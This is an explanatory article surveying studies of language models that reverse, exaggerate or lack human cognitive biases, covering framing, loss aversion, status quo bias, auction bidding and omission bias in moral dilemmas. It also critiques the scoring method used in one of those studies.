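# Language models that invert human cognitive biases and what that reveals

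## What does it mean for a model to invert a human bias?

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect the answer. Psychologists have documented dozens of these biases in people. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Many expected the models to repeat the human errors, and sometimes they do. In other tests, a model's answers do not shift at all, or shift further than people's, or shift in the opposite direction. The last case is an inverted bias, and researchers can identify one only if they know which way people's answers shift.

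### The biases in people

The standard example of framing is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. A second group of 155 read the same story with the options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option. Saving 200 out of 600 is the same as losing 400, so both groups faced the same decision, and the wording alone moved the result by 50 percentage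 points. A framing effect occurs when people's choices change because the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. In humans, the usual direction is to prefer the certain option for gains and the gamble for losses.

Anchoring is the tendency of numerical estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. Subjects who saw a high number gave higher estimates than subjects who saw a low one.

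The sunk cost effect, also known as escalation of commitment, is the tendency to continue a failing course because of what one has already spent on it. That money is gone whatever happens next, so it should not affect the decision. In 1976, the management scholar Barry Staw studied the effect in business students playing company executives. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly put more new money into it than students who had inherited the choice. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) builds its test for language models on Staw's later work. Like the 1976 study, it varies who made the earlier decision rather than how much money went into it.

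Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is why people tend to refuse a fair bet on a coin toss. Confirmation bias means discounting information that contradicts a judgment one has already made. Availability bias means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Omission bias means judging harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. For example, a doctor who gives a fatal drug seems guiltier than one who withholds a life-saving drug.

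### The paired test and the signed score

A single answer cannot reveal a bias because it doesn't show what influenced the model. Researchers therefore write two prompts. The control prompt describes a decision, and the treatment prompt repeats it and adds only the manipulation. The benchmark by Malberg and colleagues contains 30,000 of these paired tests, covering 30 biases. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must decide how much of a budget to allocate to promoting a new service package. It picks one of eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 87%, a randomly generated number.

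With people, the experimenter needs two groups, because someone who has just answered one version will remember it when reading the other. A model starts afresh with each separate request, so it can serve as its own control. Its answers do vary from one request to the next, however, and for that reason Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, put each prompt to each model ten times and compared the averages. The signed bias score in that study is:

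s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the answer scale. Two answers can be at most n − 1 points apart, so the division keeps the score between −1 and +1. The factor k is +1 or −1, and the researcher sets it so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction.

The marketing manager example has eleven options, and k = +1 because people's estimates would rise towards the anchor of 87. If the average control answer is option 6.0 (50% of the budget) and the average treatment answer is 7.5 (65%), the score is 1.5 / 10 = +0.15. If the average treatment answer is instead 4.0 (30%), the score is −2.0 / 10 = −0.20, which means the model has moved away from the anchor.

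In other tests, the bias lowers people's answers. Suppose a model rates a project on a seven-point scale, where 7 is best, after reading its success rate (control) or the matching failure rate (treatment). People give lower ratings when they read the failure rate, so k is −1. If the model's rating drops from 5.0 to 3.8, the result is −1 × (−1.2) / 6 = +0.20, a framing effect in the same direction as people's.

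A mistake here could also do the most damage. Malberg and colleagues instead subtract the treatment answer from the control answer and divide by the larger of the two. In their formula, the same framing test needs k = +1 and yields 1.2 / 5.0 = +0.24. Using that +1 in the first formula would give −0.20, a false reversal, even though the model had behaved like a person. Kraishan states both that he applied the benchmark's k as specified and that positive scores follow the human direction. Since his formula reverses the subtraction, both statements can hold only if he also reversed k, which he does not mention doing. He has released his code and data, and it would be worth checking this there before relying on any reversal in his results.

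### Four possible outcomes

Suppose people score +0.15 on the marketing problem. A model with an average control answer of 6.0 could then do any of the following.

| Average treatment answer | Signed score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | +0.15 | Human-like: the same direction and about the same size |
| 9.0 | +0.30 | Exaggerated: the same direction, larger than in people |
| 6.0 | 0 | Absent: no shift |
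| 4.0 | −0.20 | Reversed: a shift against the human direction |

The evidence needed differs from row to row. Showing that a model exaggerates a bias requires human answers to the same item, which neither Malberg and colleagues nor Kraishan collected. Their scores can distinguish a reversed bias from an absent one but cannot show that a model is more biased than people. A reversal has to be reliable. Averages of ten answers vary by chance, so a score of −0.02 on one scenario is not evidence of a reversal. Even a steady −0.20 on one scenario may reflect some quirk of that scenario, and asking the same question a thousand more times would not rule that out. Kraishan therefore treats the scenario, not the individual answer, as the unit of evidence.

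It is tempting to read a negative score as a sign of good judgment, as though the model had seen through the trick. But a model that had seen through the trick would score zero. The marketing manager who cuts the budget from 50% to 30% after reading an irrelevant number depends on that number just as much as one who raises it from 50% to 70%. The size of the score without its sign, written |s|, measures this sensitivity, and it is the same for −0.2 as for +0.2. (The argument assumes that the added material really is irrelevant, which is open to doubt for some tests.)

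Both the signed and unsigned scores are needed. A model that scores +0.2 on half of the scenarios and −0.2 on the other half has an average signed score of zero, even though every answer shifted. The unsigned score reflects these shifts, but random variation can only increase it, so even a model that ignores the manipulation completely will score slightly above zero.

A yes-or-no check for a human bias does not distinguish a model that lacks the bias from one that inverts it. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper et al., 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, collected more than 2.8 million responses, and found behaviour consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. These figures measure how often models err as people do, but not what they do the rest of the time. If two models both show the human pattern in 20% of cases, one might give steady answers in the remaining 80% while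 the other swings the opposite way in all of them. They would get the same score, though only the first would be fairly safe to consult.

### How developers make a model

A model's behavior in such a test may depend on any of several stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict each next word from the words before it. *Language models and psychological sciences* explains that the result is a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible next word. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on example instructions with suitable answers so that it responds to requests. In preference tuning, human or automated raters compare answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.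 Many recent models also go through reasoning training, which teaches them to write out their working before they answer. Users can often request a limit on the length of this working, though Kraishan found that not every model kept to it. Human judgment enters first through the pretraining text, and later through the example answers and the ratings.

### The early expectation and the first results

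Researchers expected models to copy human errors because of how models are trained. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) gave the usual reasoning in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, which is that biases affect what people write, so models that learn from this writing can inherit them. Malberg and colleagues thought biases would probably also enter during the later stages of training, when people write the instructions and rate the answers.

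*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) did most to set the pattern for this work. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the year after. Binz and Schulz gave twelve classic problems to GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations out of date, and classed all twelve answers as human-like. This supports the copying view less strongly than it may seem, because they counted an answer as human-like if it was either a common human mistake or correct, and six of the twelve were correct. Two of the correct answers came on problems that most people get wrong. One was the cab problem, in which a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies a cab as blue in a city where only 15% of cabs are blue. People tend to neglect the 15%. GPT-3 put the chance that the cab was blue at 0.4, close to the true value of 0.41.

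The answers were not robust either. When Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that the cab was black, in a city with only green and blue cabs, GPT-3 answered 0.2. It correctly solved a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over, but got it wrong when they listed the cards in a different order. They also warned of contamination, meaning that these famous problems might have been in GPT-3's training data.

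They therefore also tried pairs of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky had used to study how people treat risk. GPT-3 showed three of six human biases, including framing. In the first version of the framing problem, the player receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure extra $500 and an even chance of an extra $1,000. In the second, the player receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final sums are the same in both, but GPT-3's probability of gambling rose from 52% to 62% when the choice was about losses, a modest shift in the same direction as people's. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), another study of GPT-3, also had mixed results. It found several human effects, including priming, in which an earlier word or image influences a later response, but it did not find anchoring.

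The appendix to the paper by Binz and Schulz includes a pair of gambles on which GPT-3 reversed the usual human choices. The first choice is between a sure $5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000. The second is between a sure loss of $5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000. People tend to take the long shot in the first case and the small sure loss in the second, which is roughly why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. GPT-3's probability of choosing the long shot was about 10% for the gain and 83% for the loss. Binz and Schulz measured each bias by a log-odds ratio, which compares the odds of a choice in two problems and is positive when the human bias is present. For this pair it is about −3.8.

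GPT-3 may have learned the common human pattern of avoiding risk with gains and taking it with losses, then applied it to very small probabilities, where people depart from it. One pair of gambles tested on one old model is weak evidence for this or any other conclusion. But the shift was large and opposite to the human one, and a tally of three biases found and three not found could not show this.

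## Which human biases run backwards in language models?

Kraishan's study of October 2026 is the most direct search for reversed biases, but its test items and scoring formula give good reason to doubt its results. At face value, they show the framing effect reversed in all seven models tested, and three more biases leaning towards reversal. Firmer evidence of reversals comes from choices between keeping and changing an existing arrangement, and from bids in one kind of auction.

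### Kraishan's results

Kraishan drew 30 decision problems at random from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, and fixed the set before he ran any model on it. He tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. He ran the reasoning models under several limits on reasoning length. He collected ten answers for each combination of model, limit and prompt, making 12,350 calls in all.

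The table gives his average signed scores. The last column gives the averages that Malberg and colleagues found with the same benchmark in 20 models from 2024.

| Bias | Kraishan: mean score | 95% interval | His classification | Malberg and colleagues: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Present | +0.39 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Reversed | +0.41 |
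| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Directional | +0.33 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Directional | +0.15 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Directional | +0.07 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | Absent | +0.11 |

Kraishan calls a bias "directional" if it scores below zero in all seven models but fails a significance test. Framing also scores below zero in all seven models, and availability does in six. Longer reasoning did not reliably change any of the six biases.

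All seven models answered the same five items for each bias, so a quirk in one item could affect every model, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kraishan therefore tested whether the five item averages, taken together, differed from zero. The test statistic, t, is the overall mean divided by its standard error, which measures how much the mean might vary by chance. With only five items, t must lie beyond about ±2.78 to reach the usual 5% level, and he used a stricter threshold because he was running six such tests.

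Framing is easily significant after the correction (t = −7.57) because its five items gave similar scores. Escalation of commitment (t = −2.79) is barely significant without the correction and not significant with it. Confirmation bias (t = −2.38) and loss aversion (t = −1.91) are not significant with or without the correction.

Loss aversion has the largest mean in the table and the widest interval. Kraishan explains that how far the models lean varies across the five items, but his figures imply that the direction varies too. A mean of −0.586 and a t of −1.91 require a standard deviation of about 0.69 between items. Five scores between −1 and 0 with that mean could not spread so widely, so at least one item must have scored above zero. Four items near −0.9 and one near +0.65 would reproduce his mean, t and interval almost exactly. The way the benchmark builds these items may explain the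 split.

### What the items ask

For the framing items, Malberg and colleagues copied a study of how public managers judge performance figures. As in the earlier example, a model rates a project after reading either its success rate or its failure rate. The test is sound in this respect, because the two figures carry the same information and an unbiased model would give the same rating twice and score zero.

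Kraishan's test differs from the disease problem. It uses what psychologists call attribute framing, which describes a single quality of a thing favourably or unfavourably and offers no gamble to accept or refuse. Kraishan introduces framing as the effect that flips people's appetite for risk, but his items cannot show that because they measure ratings. On a seven-point scale, a score of −0.336 is a shift of two points, so if the sign is right, his models gave ratings two points higher when they read the failure rate. It would be very odd for a model to strongly prefer the version that mentions failure, rather than just ignore the wording.

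The loss aversion items offer a choice between a sure gain of an amount a and a gamble with an even chance of winning λ × a or losing a, where λ is greater than 2. A second prompt swaps the order of the options. Malberg and colleagues count a model as loss-averse if it takes the sure gain both times.

Suppose a is $100,000 and λ is 4. The gamble then either pays $400,000 or loses $100,000, an average gain of $150,000, compared with $100,000 for the sure option. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble. Suppose the answer scale runs from 1 (very likely option A) to 7 (very likely option B), and the sure gain is option A in the control prompt and option B in the treatment prompt. The maximiser answers 7 to the control prompt and 1 to the treatment prompt. The human bias is towards the sure gain, which would mean answering 1 and then 7, so k is +1 and the maximiser's score is (1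 − 7) / 6 = −1.

That is the most extreme reversal the scale allows, and an answerer can get it just by doing the arithmetic. A decisive answerer with no loss aversion cannot score zero on this item. The two obvious ways to score zero are to be indifferent and answer 4 both times, or to pick the same letter both times regardless of what it stands for.

If λ is 2.5, the gamble pays $250,000 or costs $100,000, an average gain of only $75,000. The same maximiser prefers the sure $100,000, answers 1 and then 7, and scores +1, as though it were severely loss-averse. The gamble's average is a × (λ − 1) / 2, which exceeds a only when λ is greater than 3. Malberg and colleagues say the gamble is more profitable on average whenever λ is above 2, which is wrong for values between 2 and 3.

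Kraishan suggests that a risk-neutral maximiser of expected value would produce his loss aversion result. This fits his data better than he indicates, because such a maximiser would score strongly negative on items with a high λ and strongly positive on items with a low one. Comparing λ with the score on each of his five items would be a simple test. But if he is right, the score shows which rule a model follows when it chooses between bets, and loss aversion does not belong on a list of reversed biases. The items also do not separate loss aversion from a plain dislike of uncertainty, which would lead a cautious manager to choose the same sure gain.

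### Are the signs the right way round?

Five of the six biases in the table have opposite signs in the two studies. For three of them the sizes are also close: 0.336 and 0.41 for framing, 0.139 and 0.15 for confirmation bias, and 0.070 and 0.07 for escalation. The two formulas divide by slightly different quantities, so an exact match would be a coincidence. The results would look like this if the models in both studies behaved in much the same way and one set of scores had its signs flipped.

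There is a simple way this could have happened. Because Kraishan's formula reverses the benchmark's subtraction, human-like shifts would come out negative if he kept the benchmark's values of k. The descriptions of the items allow a check for each bias:

- **Framing.** People's ratings fall from control to treatment, so the carried-over k produces a false reversal, as in the earlier example.
- **Confirmation bias.** The model reads arguments against its own proposal and reports how many are relevant. In the treatment prompt it has already committed to the proposal, so a human-like answer falls, and the result is the same as for framing.
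- **Availability.** The treatment prompt adds a recent example of an outcome, which raises people's estimates of how likely it is. The benchmark needs k = −1, and the carried-over value again makes a human-like shift negative.
- **Escalation of commitment.** The control prompt attributes a bad past decision to the model and the treatment prompt attributes it to someone else. People are readier to overturn someone else's decision, so the answer rises and k is −1, with the same consequence.
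- **Loss aversion.** Taking the sure gain both times should score +1. With the carried-over k it scores −1.

Anchoring stayed positive, but that doesn't necessarily count against this explanation. Anchoring has no fixed direction, because an anchor can lie above or below the answer a model would otherwise give. Malberg and colleagues' full formula can include a reference point, so it can measure whether an answer has moved closer to a particular number. Kraishan's formula has no such term. If the benchmark scores anchoring by distance from the anchor, k could be +1 for every anchoring item. His formula would then give a positive score whenever the answer rose, as it would with a high anchor such as the 87% in the marketing example.

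Kraishan offers three possible reasons why his results conflict with the earlier ones: he averaged ten answers where the earlier study scored single ones, he used only five items per bias, and his models are newer. Averaging more answers reduces noise but should not reverse a large effect. The choice of items doesn't convincingly explain the framing result either. Malberg and colleagues ran 1,000 framing tests on each model and found a positive average effect in all 20 models, from +0.10 to +0.55. Five items from that pool could show a weaker effect by chance, but they are unlikely to show a strong and consistent one in the opposite direction.

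The remaining possible explanation is that these models are newer. That would require a large effect to have changed direction at four separate developers within a year or two. Kraishan suggests that preference tuning might have pushed the models past neutral, which is possible. He also cites a finding in *The Bias is in the Details* that DeepSeek-R1, one of his seven models, resists framing better than most, which fits an absent or reversed effect better than a strongly human one. Still, a sign error seems likelier. If so, his models show ordinary framing, confirmation bias and escalation, and mostly took the sure gain on the loss aversion items.

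### Framing in other recent tests

Other work from late 2026 does not support a general reversal of the framing effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used scenarios similar to the disease problem. Each scenario puts 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares at risk. The safe option saves a third, and the risky option saves everything or nothing. The study used both gain and loss wording for every scenario, so that a difference between topics could not be mistaken for a framing effect.

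All six models chose the safe option less often when the wording was about losses. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. A large Qwen3 model, from one of the families Kraishan tested, chose the safe option 98% of the time under gain wording and 28% under loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to two, three or four cards with further details about the options before they chose. This usually narrowed the gap, but in none of the 24 combinations of model and card limit did it turn negative. (Most of the cards counted against the risky option, so some of the narrowing may have nothing to do with framing.)

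These models date from 2024 and 2025, and all answered without writing out any working. Ge and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Chandramouli and Gernand, compared 20 models and found that framing affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. So recent tests of risky choice have found the human pattern in some models and no effect in others. Neither study contradicts Kraishan, whose items involve ratings, but his result does not mean that current models gamble on gains and play safe on losses.

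One current system shows a framing reversal, but only on one problem and only in its probabilities. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model that writes no text and instead returns a choice and a set of probabilities for other software to use. They collected responses between 30 September and 5 October 2026. They tested framing with Tversky and Kahneman's original problem and an edited version, and reversed the order of the answers in half of the trials.

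On the original problem, loss wording raised the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points, the same direction as in humans. On the edited problem, it lowered that probability by 11 points. The drop was 14 points when the certain option was listed first and 7 points when the gamble was. Both intervals were narrow, so random variation between responses does not explain the drop. The wording hardly changed Jev's choices, as it took the certain option in all 1,000 responses to the edited problem and in 985 of 1,000 responses to the original. The wording might therefore affect software that acts on the probability, but it would not affect software that reads only the choice.

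A single edited problem cannot show that Jev reverses the framing effect in general, but it does show how much can depend on whether a problem is famous. A model trained on text about the disease problem could reproduce the human pattern there without having that tendency elsewhere. Imperatrice and colleagues found an even larger difference between the original and an edited version of another classic problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times. The researchers then tested 30 versions of the problem, and Jev wrongly chose the second option in 54% of responses. Nobody has yet tested its framing reversal on a similar range of versions.

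The other biases tested in Jev give little sign of a wider inversion. Jev recommended a sentence of 6.25 months for a shoplifter after reading that two dice had come up 3, and 6.55 months after reading that they had come up 9. In the human experiment from which this test was adapted, the same two numbers moved the average sentence from 5.28 to 7.81 months. Money already spent on a project raised the probability that Jev assigned to investing more by 5 to 9 points, although it rejected the investment every time.

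### A preference for change

Malberg and colleagues also found two large reversals, and the sign is clear because they state that a negative score means a preference for change. The models they tested are now old, so these results are best read as history, but they are still the broadest evidence of reversal in this literature.

One test measures status quo bias, people's tendency to stay with an existing arrangement because it exists. The model chooses between two options, one of which the prompt labels as the status quo. A second prompt moves the label to the other option. A model that judges the options on their merits chooses the same one both times and scores zero, so zero is a proper neutral point. The 20 models averaged −0.42, and all but two small ones, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5, scored below zero.

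An option tended to lose support when it was labelled as the current one. This could be reasonable, because a manager who has to choose between the present arrangement and an alternative might infer that somebody is unhappy with the present one, which would make the label weak evidence against it. But people can make the same inference, and they still tend to prefer the current option. This seems to be the most secure reversal on the benchmark.

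The other reversal was larger but reveals less about bias. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen in value and hold those that have fallen. In the test, the model owns one asset that has gained between 10% and 50% and one that has lost a similar percentage, and must choose which to sell. The second prompt swaps the two. The average score was −0.69, and all 20 models scored below zero, which means they preferred to sell the asset that had fallen.

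As with the loss aversion items, a consistent policy in either direction moves the score away from zero. Selling the losing asset can also be the sensible choice. Taking a loss may reduce an investor's tax bill, so Shefrin and Statman had to separate the disposition effect from tax considerations when they first described it in 1985. A model that had learned common investment advice might well sell the losing asset every time. The models did the opposite of what people tend to do, but we can't conclude from the score that they were biased.

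Averaging across models hides some reversals. In this benchmark, conservatism means changing one's mind too little when new evidence arrives. Each model reads three points in favour of option A and a conclusion that A is clearly better, then three points in favour of option B. The average across the 20 models was close to zero, at +0.03, but Phi-3.5 scored +0.60, which means it held strongly to the first conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.44) and Llama 3.1 8B (−0.41) leaned towards whichever option came second. The endowment effect, people's habit of asking more for something they own than they would pay to get it, averaged −0.05, with individual models between −0.29 and +0.16, which is too small and too mixed to call a reversal.

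### Underbidding in auctions

Auctions offer a cleaner test, because economists can prove what the best bid is. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. Suppose it is worth $30. If you bid $25 and the best rival bid is $27, you lose an item you could have bought for $27. If you bid $35 and the best rival bid is $33, you win but overpay by $3.

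People tend to bid too high in auctions where the best bid is the bidder's own value, but *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found that language models tend to bid too low. In auctions with three bidders whose values lay between $0 and $49, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid an average of $0.50 below its value, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. The experiment measures the distance from the best bid instead of the shift between two prompts, so it avoids the problems with k and with the neutral point. It had no human participants, so the human direction comes from earlier laboratory experiments.

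The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and these plans suggest where the underbidding comes from. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That is good advice in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays their own bid, but in a second-price auction it only reduces the chance of winning. When a plan named a sum, the actual bid almost always matched it, so the models were not slipping at the last step. They were applying the strategy for a different auction. (A plan is not a full record of how a model reached its bid, and Zhu and colleagues are careful to say so.)

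Changing how the auction was presented reduced the shortfall, which supports this reading. In one version, the price rose step by step and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay in or leave. The rules for who won and what they paid were equivalent, but the average shortfall dropped to between $0.10 and $1.20. In another version, the bidders still submitted sealed bids, but the prompt explained that a bid determines whether a bidder wins, not what the winner pays, and briefly outlined the possible outcomes. This cut the average shortfall across the four models from $2.67 to $1.13.

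Zhu and colleagues chose these models because they still made enough mistakes to study, and they report that more capable models already bid close to the true value. The reversal is real for the models they tested, but it probably reflects confusion about an unusual rule, and stronger models seem to have largely overcome that confusion.

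## Why do chatbots favour inaction and answer "no" in moral dilemmas?

Moral dilemmas rarely have an answer that everyone accepts, but researchers can still compare a model's answers with people's and check whether the model's answers stay consistent when only the wording changes. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did both with four chatbots that are now several generations old. The chatbots favoured inaction more strongly than people do. Most of them also favoured the word "no", which people hardly do.

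### How the design separates the two biases

Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague for fraud, and a chatbot answers "no". The chatbot may favour inaction, lean towards the word "no", or have judged that reporting would do more harm than good. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with one question, so they need to vary independently which choice requires action and which choice "yes" stands for.

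404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the idea with a roommate who has a serious problem when you have an important meeting. You are either already in the meeting and have to leave it to help her, or sitting with her before it starts and have to leave her to attend. Asking two questions about each situation gives four versions, and the table shows how four people would answer them.

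| Situation | Question | Omission bias only | Bias towards "no" only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the meeting | Do you leave the meeting to help? | No | No | No | Yes |
| In the meeting | Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | Yes | No | Yes or no | No |
| With your roommate | Do you leave her to attend the meeting? | No | No | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you stay with her rather than attend? | Yes | No | Yes or no | Yes |

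The person with neither bias thinks helping matters more than the meeting, so they help in all four versions. Someone who cared more about the meeting would give the opposite answer in every row. The person with only omission bias never moves, so they help only when they are already sitting with the roommate. The person with only a bias towards "no" refuses to leave the meeting and also refuses to stay in it. Someone with both biases answers "no" when that means staying put. When "yes" means staying put, the biases conflict, and the answer depends on which is stronger.

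Researchers compare percentages rather than single answers. Imagine a model that answers "no" 90% of the time to the two questions about leaving and 40% of the time to the two about staying. It chooses inaction 90% of the time on the first pair and 60% on the second, an average of 75%, which is 25 percentage points above an even split. It answers "no" 65% of the time on average, or 15 points above an even split. On the questions about leaving, "no" also means inaction, so the two biases add up to 40 points and bring the rate of inaction to 90%. Anyone who asked only those questions could not tell how much of the inaction came from a bias toward answering "no".

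### What people and models answered

In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that each person and model answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems. The dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The researchers asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, and Dolan reports that they did so whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

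For Study 2, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and recruited 474 new participants. The models again showed a stronger omission bias, and the rewording exposed their lean towards "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception in this study.

Famous or historical dilemmas are unlike most of what users ask, so Study 3 used the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The sample was 491 people, and the models again showed both biases. 404 Media reports that the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Even the least affected model was about twice as sensitive to the wording as people were.

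Omission bias in people is well established. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, repeated a classic 1991 experiment with 313 participants and found the bias again. The models' omission bias in Studies 1 and 2 therefore counts as an exaggerated human bias. The everyday dilemmas in Study 3 are less clear, because Dolan reports that people showed neither bias strongly. The models may have had a bias that people lacked, at least for problems of that kind.

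The lean towards "no" has no strong human counterpart in these dilemmas. In surveys, people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested models for this tendency and found a lean towards "no" instead. The lean may therefore be a reversed human bias in surveys, but in moral dilemmas it is better described as a new bias.

Status quo bias favours the current arrangement, while omission bias favours not acting. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 1992 experiment by Ritov and Baron that separated the two in people. This distinction may explain why some models favour inaction in moral dilemmas, while Malberg and colleagues found a preference for change in models of about the same age. Their benchmark tested status quo bias with managers' decisions, whereas acting in a moral dilemma often means doing something for which others could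 blame you. A model could recommend change to a manager and still avoid blame in a dilemma, though neither study tested this.

Cheung and colleagues attribute both biases to the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, because a Llama model showed them only after that training.

### More altruistic than people, but only sometimes

In a collective action problem, such as saving water in a drought, everyone does better if everyone contributes, but each person does even better by letting the others contribute. Across the nine problems of this kind in Study 1, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

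This may improve on human judgment for some purposes, but it still departs from it. If a water company asked a model how many residents would cut their use in a drought, and the model answered as though residents were as generous as its own advice, the company would overestimate how much water it would save. Contributing is also a real sacrifice, and a chatbot that nearly always recommends it gives its user little idea that many reasonable people would decline.

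The models' altruism also depended on whether it required action. 404 Media reports results for questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Averaged over both kinds of question, the models were altruistic about 75% of the time and people about 50%, with the entire difference coming from questions where altruism meant doing nothing. A generous adviser should recommend helping in both cases, so at least part of the models' apparent generosity was omission bias.

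### A larger test of omission bias

In *OMIT the Action* (October 2026), Lee, Song and colleagues criticise the 2025 evidence for relying on models from only a few families and on 13 pairs of vignettes taken from research on people, with no explicit method for choosing them. They also say that it covers only the conflict between utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences, and deontology, which judges it by duties and rules. This last criticism fits Studies 1 and 2 better than Study 3, which involves roommates and partners. The small number of model families is a more serious limitation, because four models from three developers cannot show what chatbots do in general.

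Their benchmark, OMIT, starts from 680 ambiguous scenarios in an existing collection. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote each scenario as two versions with opposite outcomes if the person does nothing. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the action version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to do it. In the omission version, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop them.

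Two "no" answers mean the deer goes on suffering in one version and dies quickly in the other. Lee and colleagues count such a pair as omission bias. They count two "yes" answers as action bias, and one "yes" and one "no" as consistent, because the deer's fate is then the same in both versions.

The researchers wanted scenarios on which moral theories disagree. To find them, they had GPT-4.1 mini answer every pair in five roles: a utilitarian, a follower of Kant's ethics of duty, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist (who prioritises relationships and dependence) and a contractualist (who seeks the choice nobody could reasonably reject). They kept a scenario only if at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. Of 657 usable pairs, 218 passed.

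The table gives the results, as percentages of pairs, for all 13 models that Lee and colleagues tested. The last column is omission bias minus action bias.

| Model | "No" twice (omission bias) | "Yes" twice (action bias) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | +54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | +44.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | +42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | +25.2 |
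| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | +22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | +20.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | +19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | +17.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | +15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | −2.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | −16.4 |

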